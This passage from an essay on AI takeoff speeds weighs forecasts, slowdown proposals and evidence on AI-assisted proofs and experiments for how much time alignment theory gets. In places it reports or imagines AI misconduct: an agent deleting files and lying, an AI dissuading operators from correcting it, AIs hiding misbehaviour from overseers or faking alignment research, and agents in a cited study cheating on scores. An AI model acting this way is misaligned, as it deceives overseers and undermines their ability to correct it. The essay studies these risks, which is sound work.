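where $T_i$ is the time the $i$-th doubling takes and $p$, with a median of 0.3, measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. With $r = 1.2$, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. With $r = 2.4$ it takes 11% less, and with $r = 0.6$ it takes 15% more.

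The third quantity is the distance to the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden assume that $r$ falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after which progress slows. To find the limit, they compare the computing power needed to train such an AI with a rough estimate of what a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. They conclude that AI could become 100 to a million times more efficient before it learns as efficiently as a person. They then add the gains possible from learning better than a person does, for example with more relevant data and fewer biological constraints. The total is 6 to 16 tenfold improvements, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

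They ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges, counting a "year of progress" as a year of AI progress at the recent rate from software and computing power together. In about 60% of the simulations, software alone produced at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it produced at least ten. The chances of the same progress within four months were about 40% and 10%. In a version where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of at least ten years of progress within one year rose to 32%.

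The length of this window depends on how much progress separates arrival from the deadline. The window is probably under a year if people lose control of the outcome after three years' worth of progress, and probably longer than a year if it takes ten years' worth. The simulations also assume that the developer never stops to understand what it has built or to make it safe, so they describe a company that isn't waiting for theory.

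The speed-up of 8 is far below 900 largely because experiments need computing power. Mathematics needs very little, which is encouraging for theorists. If AI could do every step of a theoretical chain, the chain might go up to 30 times faster while software progress went only 8 times faster. That ratio of almost 4 is better than the 2.1 that Soares's 25-year chains would need. Reaching it depends on AI being as good at theory as at AI research, which the model doesn't cover.

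One reader of Davidson's model asked why it allowed a factor of 3 to 30 for "fundamental improvements in the brain's learning algorithm" and not 300 or three million, and worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence. Davidson agreed that this part was especially ungrounded, and that somebody could reasonably use a much wider range and expect more dramatic explosions. When he raised the upper end a millionfold, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points, so the first estimate depends less on this assumption. Another reader pointed out that automated researchers can't find a second internet's worth of training data. Davidson called the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

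### The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), published with *AI 2027*, estimated how long people without AI help would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by how much AI would speed up the work. The forecast assumed that a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human programmer faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, would exist in March 2027. The median time from then to superintelligence was about a year.

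| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of AI research | Human-pace research since the superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 0 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | about 4 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | about 23 years |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | about 118 years |

The last column adds up their central estimates for each step (4, 19 and 95 years), which is only roughly valid. The totals are also the years of theory work people would get done by each date if AI sped up theory exactly as much as AI research. In that case, theory would get four years if the deadline came with the first superhuman AI researcher, and more than a century, within thirteen months, if it came with superintelligence. It would be rash to count on most of that century, because it falls in the final five months, when people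 would understand least of what was going on and the speed-up would come from AI vastly better at AI research than anyone alive.

The forecast is very uncertain. Its 80% range for the date of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and according to a disclaimer added in December 2025, it relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of a takeoff faster than the *AI 2027* median, by their rough calculation.

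In the same month, the AI Futures Project published the model that replaced it. The new model tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. At the median settings, improvements in taste alone aren't enough for an explosion, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. The doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. Growing computing power also contributes to progress, so a takeoff could continue without an explosion.

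Eli Lifland adjusted the model's results for factors it leaves out, such as automated chip production. He put the chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence at 30% within one year and 60% within three. That leaves a 40% chance that it takes more than three years or never happens. A window that long in a forecast from the *AI 2027* team would probably surprise many people who use the short-timelines argument.

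The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates more than its view of the takeoff. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The most recent revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), makes the takeoff somewhat slower because the model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI with each improved algorithm, whereas earlier versions let improvements take effect immediately. One forecaster suspected that the model still left out other delays of this kind, so he set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations. Training delays slow capabilities research more than theory, since researchers can use a theorem in the next proof without training a model first.

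These forecasts are for progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Their precision is also open to question. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, objects in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, one of which can by itself move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research in late 2032.

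A takeoff may also speed up theoretical work that has to be done in sequence much less than it increases total research labour. Davidson and Houlden cite an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, that six years of AI progress might turn 30,000 AI researchers who think 30 times faster than people into 30 million who think 120 times faster. Total labour would increase 4,000-fold, but sequential work would go only four times faster, unless the more capable researchers also needed fewer steps.

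### When crunch time is usable

In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that by default, about 12 months would pass between automated AI research and superintelligence that people couldn't control. She was fairly optimistic about using those months to have AI work on alignment and on society's other defences. But she would much rather have ten years, and said a year "is just not enough time".

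Her plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to transform safety research but not yet uncontrollable. People have to notice that it is coming, and it has to last at least six months or a year even if nobody slows down. If AI passes some threshold and becomes superintelligent within days or weeks, the plan fails, probably before anyone notices.

The start of crunch time may be hard to notice, because a company far ahead of its rivals could keep its best models to itself. So Cotra wants companies to report their best internal test results on a regular schedule. She would also like to know what share of changes to their code AI both writes and reviews, because research can only go so fast while people must approve everything.

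Even a long enough window can also be useless if AI acquires its abilities in an unlucky order. It might become excellent at AI research but at nothing else, not even similar-looking safety research. Cotra imagines systems that can only make the next model learn from less data. For six months or a year, everybody would know that crunch time had begun but have no useful work to give these systems, until one of them found a design that was good at everything. Rob Wiblin, who was interviewing her, replied that such a narrow AI isn't very dangerous in itself. That is true, but the danger comes from its successor, and by then the window would be over.

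Cotra expects AI to be worse at subjects further from programming and machine-learning experiments. Her friends who do machine-learning research were already getting a great deal of help from AI all day, while she got much less with grant decisions and what she called "weird thinking". Safety research that resembles ordinary machine learning should therefore progress well in crunch time, but moral philosophy might not.

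Alignment theory falls on both sides of this divide. Cotra considered it plausible that AI would become really good at mathematics, which has since happened. She thought funders might in that case deliberately move towards more mathematical kinds of safety work. The conceptual part of theory is closer to weird thinking. Theorists would be unlucky if AI could prove anything they state before it could help them decide what to state, while capabilities research needed no such decisions.

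AI in crunch time is by definition good at AI research, so people could partly remedy its weaknesses by using it to train models for the subjects where it is weak. This would use up some of crunch time, and someone with access to the AI would have to want it done. Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies don't redirect much of their AI labour. A company with the AI equivalent of 100,000 very capable people might assign 100 of them to safety. Theory could make do with a small share better than most research, since its steps have to be done in sequence and so occupy few researchers, but only if someone remembers to include it.

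Theorists outside the companies also need to be able to buy access to the models. Cotra expects they can early in crunch time, when the leading companies will probably be within about a month of each other and have to compete for customers. Later, the leader may pull ahead and keep its models private, or computing power may become too expensive for a nonprofit. An independent group could therefore lose access well before the takeoff ends.

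### Whether the window has begun to open

The AI Futures Model's forecasters used to assume, for simplicity, that AI was not yet speeding up AI research. They dropped this assumption in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* because they estimated that the speedup had become too large to ignore.

They also cite preliminary results from P-Zero Research on research taste, the skill that AI masters after coding in their model. On tasks with verifiable answers, Anthropic's Opus 5 did about as well as human experts. Lifland raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, and another of the forecasters took the result as a sign that fully automated coding might be nearer too.

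Kokotajlo and Lifland had allowed about four months between an AI that codes better than anyone and one that also does research better than anyone, with a 15% chance of no gap at all. If research taste reaches human level before coding is fully automatic, that gap could shrink to almost nothing, which would shorten the takeoff. But P-Zero's tasks have answers that somebody can check, while nobody can quickly check whether a problem deserves a year of work.

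Estimates of how much AI speeds people up vary widely. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR considers this result too low because programmers who expected the most help were less willing to take part. Greenblatt's private estimate for all the labour in AI research was 1.7 times. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer for coding was 4 times, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. Employees may well overrate the tool they build, but a constant bias wouldn't explain the rise.

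Kokotajlo settled on a factor of 2 for coding, with the gain over unaided work (the factor minus 1) doubling every five months. He expects full automation of coding at a factor of about 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from the middle of 2026, that is the spring of 2028.

So the window has probably begun to open for AI research, though it isn't yet the crunch time Cotra described. Her 12 months start when AI does all or nearly all of the research at a leading company, and Kokotajlo's figures put even the full automation of coding in 2028. Theorists can already use the same models as AI researchers, but the formula depends on how much faster those models make theory, which none of these figures measures. The figures do suggest that theorists have fewer years left at human pace than a forecast of arrival in the 2030s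 would imply, because the change is gradual and has already started.

### What a slow takeoff changes besides time

A slow takeoff would also affect who works on alignment and what they can observe. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk* (2022) that in a slow takeoff, problems show up early and industry does much of the work on them. A company whose coding agent deletes a customer's files and lies about it has good reason to fix the agent, even if its managers aren't worried about human extinction.

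Problems that companies run into anyway will attract far more money and people than theory ever has, and most of those people will solve them by experiment. A theorist who spends five years on one of these problems may find that engineers have already solved it with a cruder method. But early problems also give theorists real cases to check their definitions against. If an actual agent satisfies a definition of "accepts correction" while talking its operators out of correcting it, the definition is plainly wrong, and theorists can see this without having to imagine the case first. This could shorten the conceptual steps, which AI may help with least.

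Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt that the most important problems will show up early. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would hold back, because its operators would catch it, whereas an AI that could hide everything might act. Earlier still, a weaker AI would learn to avoid whatever its operators object to, and they would be pleased with its behavior. If he is right, a slow takeoff would provide plenty of evidence about the failures that weak systems can't hide, but misleading evidence about the rest. Theory is most useful for these hidden failures, because people have to work them out before they can see them.

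David Manheim, another writer on AI risk, argues that aligning AGI does not align superintelligence. Methods that work on AI of about human ability may depend on people checking what it does, which later becomes impossible. If takeoff lasts a few weeks, the distinction hardly matters to a theorist, because a result that comes too late for AGI also comes too late for superintelligence. If several years separate the two, developers might get the first AGI to behave with practical methods and no deep theory, and still need the theory for superintelligence.

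Some theoretical questions become urgent only once AIs design their own successors, such as how an AI's goals survive that process. People can manage without an answer while they design and train each new model themselves. Cotra's plan has each generation of AI help align the next, so somebody must eventually know what has to stay the same between generations and how to tell whether it has. An answer found two years after the first AGI arrives would come too late for that system, but it may still help align its successors, provided the first AGI behaves well enough for people to remain in charge.

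## What a deliberate slowdown would add

Governments and AI companies could also lengthen the window by slowing or pausing AI development. How much this would help alignment theory depends on when the delay happens as well as how long it lasts.

### Early and late delays

By the formula $E = A + m \cdot w$, a month of delay adds one month of research if it comes before AI can help with theory, and $m$ months if it comes during crunch time. The larger gain depends on theorists being able to keep using the AI. If a government reacted to an accident by switching off the most capable models, $m$ would fall towards 1, and a late delay would add about as much research as an early one. A slowdown also holds back the AI that theorists work with, so $m$ stays near its level when the slowdown began. By this arithmetic, the best time to slow down is the last moment at which people can still control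 the AI.

Nobody knows when that moment is, which is a good reason to start earlier. Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. If Christiano is right, anyone who waits for a higher $m$ may miss the chance to slow down.

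Cotra would rather have ten years of crunch time than the default of about one. She told 80,000 Hours that people worried about AI expect an explosive change lasting anywhere from a week to five years and want to stretch it to perhaps a decade, while those who want faster development expect the change to take 50 or 100 years and would like it to take 35. Soares's chains have 21 years of work left, so extending the window from one year to ten lowers the speed-up needed from 21 times to 2.1. Even if a fifth of that work has to go at human pace, speeding up the rest about 2.9 times is enough.

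A gradual slowdown is safer for theory than a complete stop followed by a jump. While a company isn't allowed to train bigger models, its researchers can still find better algorithms. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call such unused progress an overhang. When the limit ends, or a company breaks it, the company can catch up very quickly. Suppose a stop adds six months to the time before AI can help with theory, but the catch-up afterwards shortens crunch time by one month. With $m = 10$, that lost month is worth ten months of theory work, so the stop leaves theory four months worse off.

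Larsen and colleagues still favour slowing down. They point out that an overhang does net harm only if the later speed-up outweighs the serial time gained, and that governments or companies could lift the limits gradually. Nearly every method of slowing AI creates some overhang. For instance, a company that moves computing power from capabilities to safety can later move it back.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

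On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research.

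Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The next day, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the AI Futures Project's model, the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this slightly too low.

The six weeks is the delay to one training run, and the 2 to 3 days is the resulting delay to dangerous AI. The main reason for the gap, which Lifland mentions, is that Anthropic continues its research in the meantime. Its staff can use any better methods they find by January, so the later run should produce a better model than the November run would have.

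The analysis by Larsen and colleagues suggests a further reason, although it concerns a different proposal, a cap on how well models may do in pretraining. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That training includes reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Companies can continue this later training while the next pretraining run is on hold.

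So the delay adds very little to the time available for theory. It is still useful for the security and alignment work Anthropic wanted to do on one particular model, which gets the full six weeks. One reader of StanislavKrym's (2026) link post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* pointed out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If any of them work on theory, this could help it more than the delay does.

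The 14-day wait has a larger effect, though it sounds smaller, because it applies to every new frontier model and slows the loop in which AI improves AI. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to superintelligence on the AI Futures Project's takeoff model.

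| Measure | Modelled postponement | Theory work gained at $m = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days (dangerous capabilities) | 20–30 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days (superintelligence) | about 1 year |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days (superintelligence) | about 3.5 years |

The last column is illustrative and probably too generous, because it assumes that the whole postponement falls in a period when theory progresses ten times faster.

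Waiting periods gain so little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström was almost speechless at how short 14 days is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would follow once AI was rapidly improving itself. If all research stopped for 14 days each time, the pauses would total 12 weeks, more than twice the 37 days in the table.

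How a waiting period affects theorists depends on which work it restricts as well as how long it lasts. Anthropic's rule bars a new model only from capabilities research, so for 14 days its alignment researchers may use a better model than their capabilities colleagues. This raises the ratio $m/c$, which determines how much theory gets done when AI speeds up both kinds of research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes barring a new model from all internal work except safety testing, so theorists would have to wait for it too.

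According to Gould and Bostock, Amodei argued in his first essay on pacing, in September, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a sixth of a year. Lifland thinks even two years would be too few and wants many, because he doesn't believe people are that close to knowing how to align superintelligence, with or without AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time he wants, so he concludes that a long enough slowdown probably needs an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

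### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a delay of many years is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Its scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation to governments rather than a prediction of what they will do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, to make all AI research public, and to let each other check for cheating. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Kokotajlo explained on a Lawfare podcast in August that it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

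Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the research in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, AI companies keep improving their models until the mid-2030s, under a ceiling that both governments raise together, and then stop at about the level of the greatest human geniuses. Guards and other AIs watch these models in sealed data centres, so people can use their work without fully trusting them. The first task is to make the models trustworthy enough that they don't fake their alignment research. After that, the world can put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment.

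Much of this work would be alignment theory. In the best case, researchers would replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it is aligned, or at least that it accepts correction. People and AIs would also work out what values the AI should have, a process Alexander describes as something between research and debate.

The billions of researcher-years are a poor measure of how much serial work would get done. Alexander writes that the pause at genius level lasts about ten years, but on the scenario's own dates, from the mid-2030s to 2040, it is closer to five. Five years would allow five serial years of work if the AIs think at human speed, however many copies run, and 150 if they think 30 times faster. Plan A does protect theorists' access to AI, because the agreement makes the models available to everyone in the world.

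The proposal also gives reasons not to make the delay much longer. Arms-control agreements tend to collapse eventually, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The proposal estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a country secretly using the remaining chips could set off its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. In time, better chips and algorithms would let people train dangerous AI on university computers, which no inspector could monitor. Alexander concludes that the world should get what it needs from the agreement within a decade or two.

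Plan A could also start too late. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he considers 2030 a rather late date for superintelligence, although it is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project. An agreement in 2029 would not help if superintelligence arrived in 2028. Kokotajlo also partly regrets that nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic regulation is easier to achieve than a deal and would make one more likely.

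### Whether ten years would be enough

Some people think that even ten years with human-level AI would probably not be enough to align superintelligence. In an online discussion of MIRI's strategy, Buck Shlegeris said that, as he understood it, Yudkowsky thinks humanity would be doomed even if it paused for ten years and could use AGI throughout to work on the problem. Shlegeris disagreed, and thought this difference explained many of their other disagreements.

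Yudkowsky's own estimate, in a 2023 essay for *Time*, is less absolute. He wrote that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could reasonably take at least half as long as the roughly 60 years AI research had taken by then, or about 30 years. He didn't say how much of that time human-level AI could save. If it tripled the speed of every step, 30 years of serial work would fit into a ten-year pause. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that alignment isn't impossible in principle, and that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

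Another participant in the discussion also thought Shlegeris had overstated the view. This person expected Yudkowsky to bet on failure even with the ten years, but to give humanity noticeably better odds. One reason for pessimism was that researchers probably wouldn't do the work needed to keep human-level AI safely under control that long. The other was that alignment needs "technical philosophy", and AI companies aren't directing their AI at that kind of work.

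The same participant was about 60% confident that alignment requires hard philosophical work that takes a lot of serial time and that people can only partly hand over to AI. This person thought it crazy to put the chance below 15%, and even 15% seemed enough to justify an indefinite pause. Shlegeris replied that a 15% chance doesn't make a long pause necessary. If there is an 85% chance that alignment doesn't need so much serial time, the best use of extra effort may be to prepare for that case, particularly since governments will probably underestimate the danger and refuse a long pause.

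Another participant thought it would be natural to spend a thousand years on careful research when humanity's whole future is at stake, and that three years and ten years were both far too short. The reply was that people can agree about the thousand years and still aim for ten, if ten is the most that governments might accept.

None of them said how many years of thinking alignment needs that only people can do, although the answer could settle whether a ten-year pause is long enough. If alignment needs twelve years of such work in sequence, ten years is too short however fast the AI is. If it needs six, the remaining four years are enough for forty years of other research, provided AI speeds that research up tenfold.

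Plan A makes the task somewhat easier, because researchers only have to produce human-level AI that people can trust within its ten years. Alexander writes that if those AIs then say they need until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, people should give them that long. But somebody still has to decide when the AIs are trustworthy, and a Plan A co-author has conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default.

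## How much AI speeds up theoretical research

AI that is bad at philosophy could still help alignment theorists a lot, because much of their work, such as proving things, isn't philosophy. Researchers in other parts of alignment run experiments. AI's results in 2026 differ so much between philosophy, proofs and experiments that no single speed-up figure describes all three.

For the AI with a shutdown button, theorists have to define "accepts correction", which is what alignment theory needs most, and then prove whether any agent can satisfy the definition. An engineer could instead train an existing model to interfere with its button less often on a test. That experiment would show whether one model does better on one test, which is useful but doesn't improve the definition.

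### Proving stated theorems

In 2026 AI began to resolve mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Williams (2026) describes these results in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. It was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

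Four days later OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, which Andreas Maier described that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October the company had published a method for multiplying two very large $n$-by-$n$ tables of numbers in about $n^{9/4}$ arithmetic operations. Outside researchers have since re-proved that result. The November paper proves that no method can do better, and OpenAI formalised the exponent so that a computer could check it.

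People chose these questions long before AI could answer them. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, Paul Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, and computer scientists have been looking for faster ways to multiply matrices since the 1960s. OpenAI's models then produced the arguments for the unit distance and matrix results. The matrix result went against the expectations of many researchers, who thought the exponent was 2. A theorist who asks whether any agent can meet a given definition could therefore expect AI to help find the answer, even if the theorist has guessed wrong.

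A person also chose the approach for the Riemann hypothesis. In an account quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he wanted to combine two quite different ideas that he had seen work together in a simplified setting, and he led Claude to a similar setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

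In his example, Claude contributed a new idea as well as a great deal of calculation. Mathematicians had already proved a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, and that proof depends on a function that vanishes many times over at the same points. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to this function. Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to $X$, the chain would have $\sqrt{X}$ links, or a thousand for the first million numbers.

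This is some evidence that AI can find concepts. In March the mathematician Terence Tao had told Patel that the hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas of it. But a concept used in a proof is good enough if the proof works. Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Nobody had to decide whether Riemann had asked the right question, whereas in alignment theory, choosing the right question is often most of the work.

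In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude went a little further towards choosing a question. Anthropic reports that Claude was asked to try the problem and failed, but found a different result along the way. It offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then worked out how the result related to earlier research. So AI can sometimes notice that it has found something worth reporting, although in this case people chose the area and judged the finding's value.

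In the search for unusual elliptic curves, AI has also pushed a human method much further than people had, but without settling the question behind the search. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Mathematicians still don't know whether ranks can grow forever, which is what makes the records interesting. According to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*, the last advance by people took 18 years, after which Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. Bischoff's *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reported in September that Claude needed only days. By November the record stood at 32 or more. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* traced the searches to a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

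None of this gives a value of $m$ even for proofs. Dividing 18 years by a few days gives a factor of more than a thousand, but 18 years is the gap between two records, and people presumably weren't searching full time. Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann proof runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. Tao had recently speculated that a proof might come in 2050, but he meant one with AI's help, so his guess doesn't show how long people would have needed without it.

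Understanding the proof is also taking longer than checking that it is correct. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he finished four computer checks of the proof's 17 million lines of Lean within a day of the announcement. His guide for human readers, which he is writing with three AI systems, grew from 164 pages to 265 overnight, but it still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. If theorists need to understand one result before they can choose the next question, $m$ should include this slower step too.

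### Running experiments with a score

The best evidence on AI and alignment experiments comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had AI agents try to train one of ten bad behaviors out of a small open model. The behaviors included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), obeying disguised harmful requests, and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). The models had roughly two to seven billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

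For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picked a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Once an AI monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see one another's results and build on one another's code. The rules forbade training on benchmark data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

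The score measured how much of the gap to perfect behaviour a method closed. If a model scores $b$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method closes

$$\frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the gap. A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of it. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the results, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also threw out methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

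The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking), with 82% for deception. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods picked for further testing kept their benefit on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In another experiment, agents spent a week on each of two much larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten failures together.

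For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. The researchers couldn't test an idea and improve it, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck.

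In a second comparison, which is harder to explain away, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's opinion about where to start added no measurable benefit on problems like these.

The gain in speed is less impressive than the result. The agents took 6.4 hours and the researchers up to eight, although only the agents' time included training and testing. The saving in money is much clearer. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost about $130 in total, not counting the graphics chips. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, one human idea could cost $1,200. Cheap labour lets people run many more attempts at once, which helps a search far more than it helps work in which each step depends on the last.

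This is alignment research but not alignment theory. People had already decided what counts as deception and had built tests for it, so each agent could find out within about an hour whether its latest idea worked. Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly for that reason, and they contrast them with problems where people struggle to judge success, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. A theorist who proposes a definition of "accepts correction" can't run a program to score it.

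Theorists couldn't simply write such a program either. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which agents cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score or hiding their use of benchmark data. An AI that optimised a definition against a list of test cases could likewise produce one that handles every case on the list but fails on a case nobody had thought of, which is the kind of case theorists are needed to find.

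### Finding the right concepts

Evidence about conceptual work consists mostly of a few researchers' accounts of their own experience. In March 2026, somebody asked on LessWrong, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether anyone was using AI to work directly on theoretical alignment. A researcher who works with David Lorell replied that Lorell tries to hand something to a language model about once a day. According to the researcher, the models worked best as "Google Search Plus Plus", finding relevant known facts. Occasionally they combined several known facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they were almost always useless, producing text that sounded relevant but made no sense.

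That answer is from two months before the unit distance result, so it describes models that had not yet solved any famous problem. Later in the discussion, someone asked whether two newer models, Fable and Sol, were any different, adding that they had noticed no significant difference but had become lazy about testing. One person replied that AI had begun to speed up the team's coding dramatically even before Fable, but was otherwise still mostly a better search engine. Another said that it was too early to tell, but that both models were definitely better at the things their predecessors already did fairly well.

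These reports come from a very small number of people, none of whom timed anything, but they fit what agent foundations researchers say about their work. In his 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair explains why the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. He wants to understand agents in the real world, but he works almost entirely with mathematics. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. A pure mathematician can study any objects that seem interesting, but Altair needs objects that match real agents, and he says the field is still working out which ones do.

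Altair models agent foundations on the theory of computation. Once Alan Turing and others had found a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, people could make progress on important questions without checking each step against reality. For example, they designed fully general programming languages before anyone had built a computer that could run them. If agent foundations develops the same way, AI might help only slightly until somebody finds the right definition of an agent, and then enormously, because the work after that is mostly proving things about the definition.

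A commenter on Altair's essay disputed the comparison, arguing that computation may be unusual in having such a tidy definition and that people remember the few elegant theories that turned out to apply to the world but forget the many that didn't. The commenter also thought Altair was wrong to see no use for experiments, since theorists could test their ideas on humans and today's AI models, both of which behave somewhat like agents. Altair had argued that current models don't display what he is trying to understand. Another reader defended him with a list of concepts that came from thinking first, including Turing machines and Einstein's work on simultaneity. The commenter replied that those ideas succeeded because scientists then compared them with observations and threw out what failed.

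The value of $m$ depends heavily on who is right. If the critic is right, a theorist could propose a definition, have AI agents test it on a hundred models overnight and discard it the next morning, much as Chen and colleagues' agents discarded training methods. The conceptual part of theory would then speed up along with experiments. If Altair is right, theorists would learn little from those tests about the systems he cares about, and would still have to find most bad definitions by thinking.

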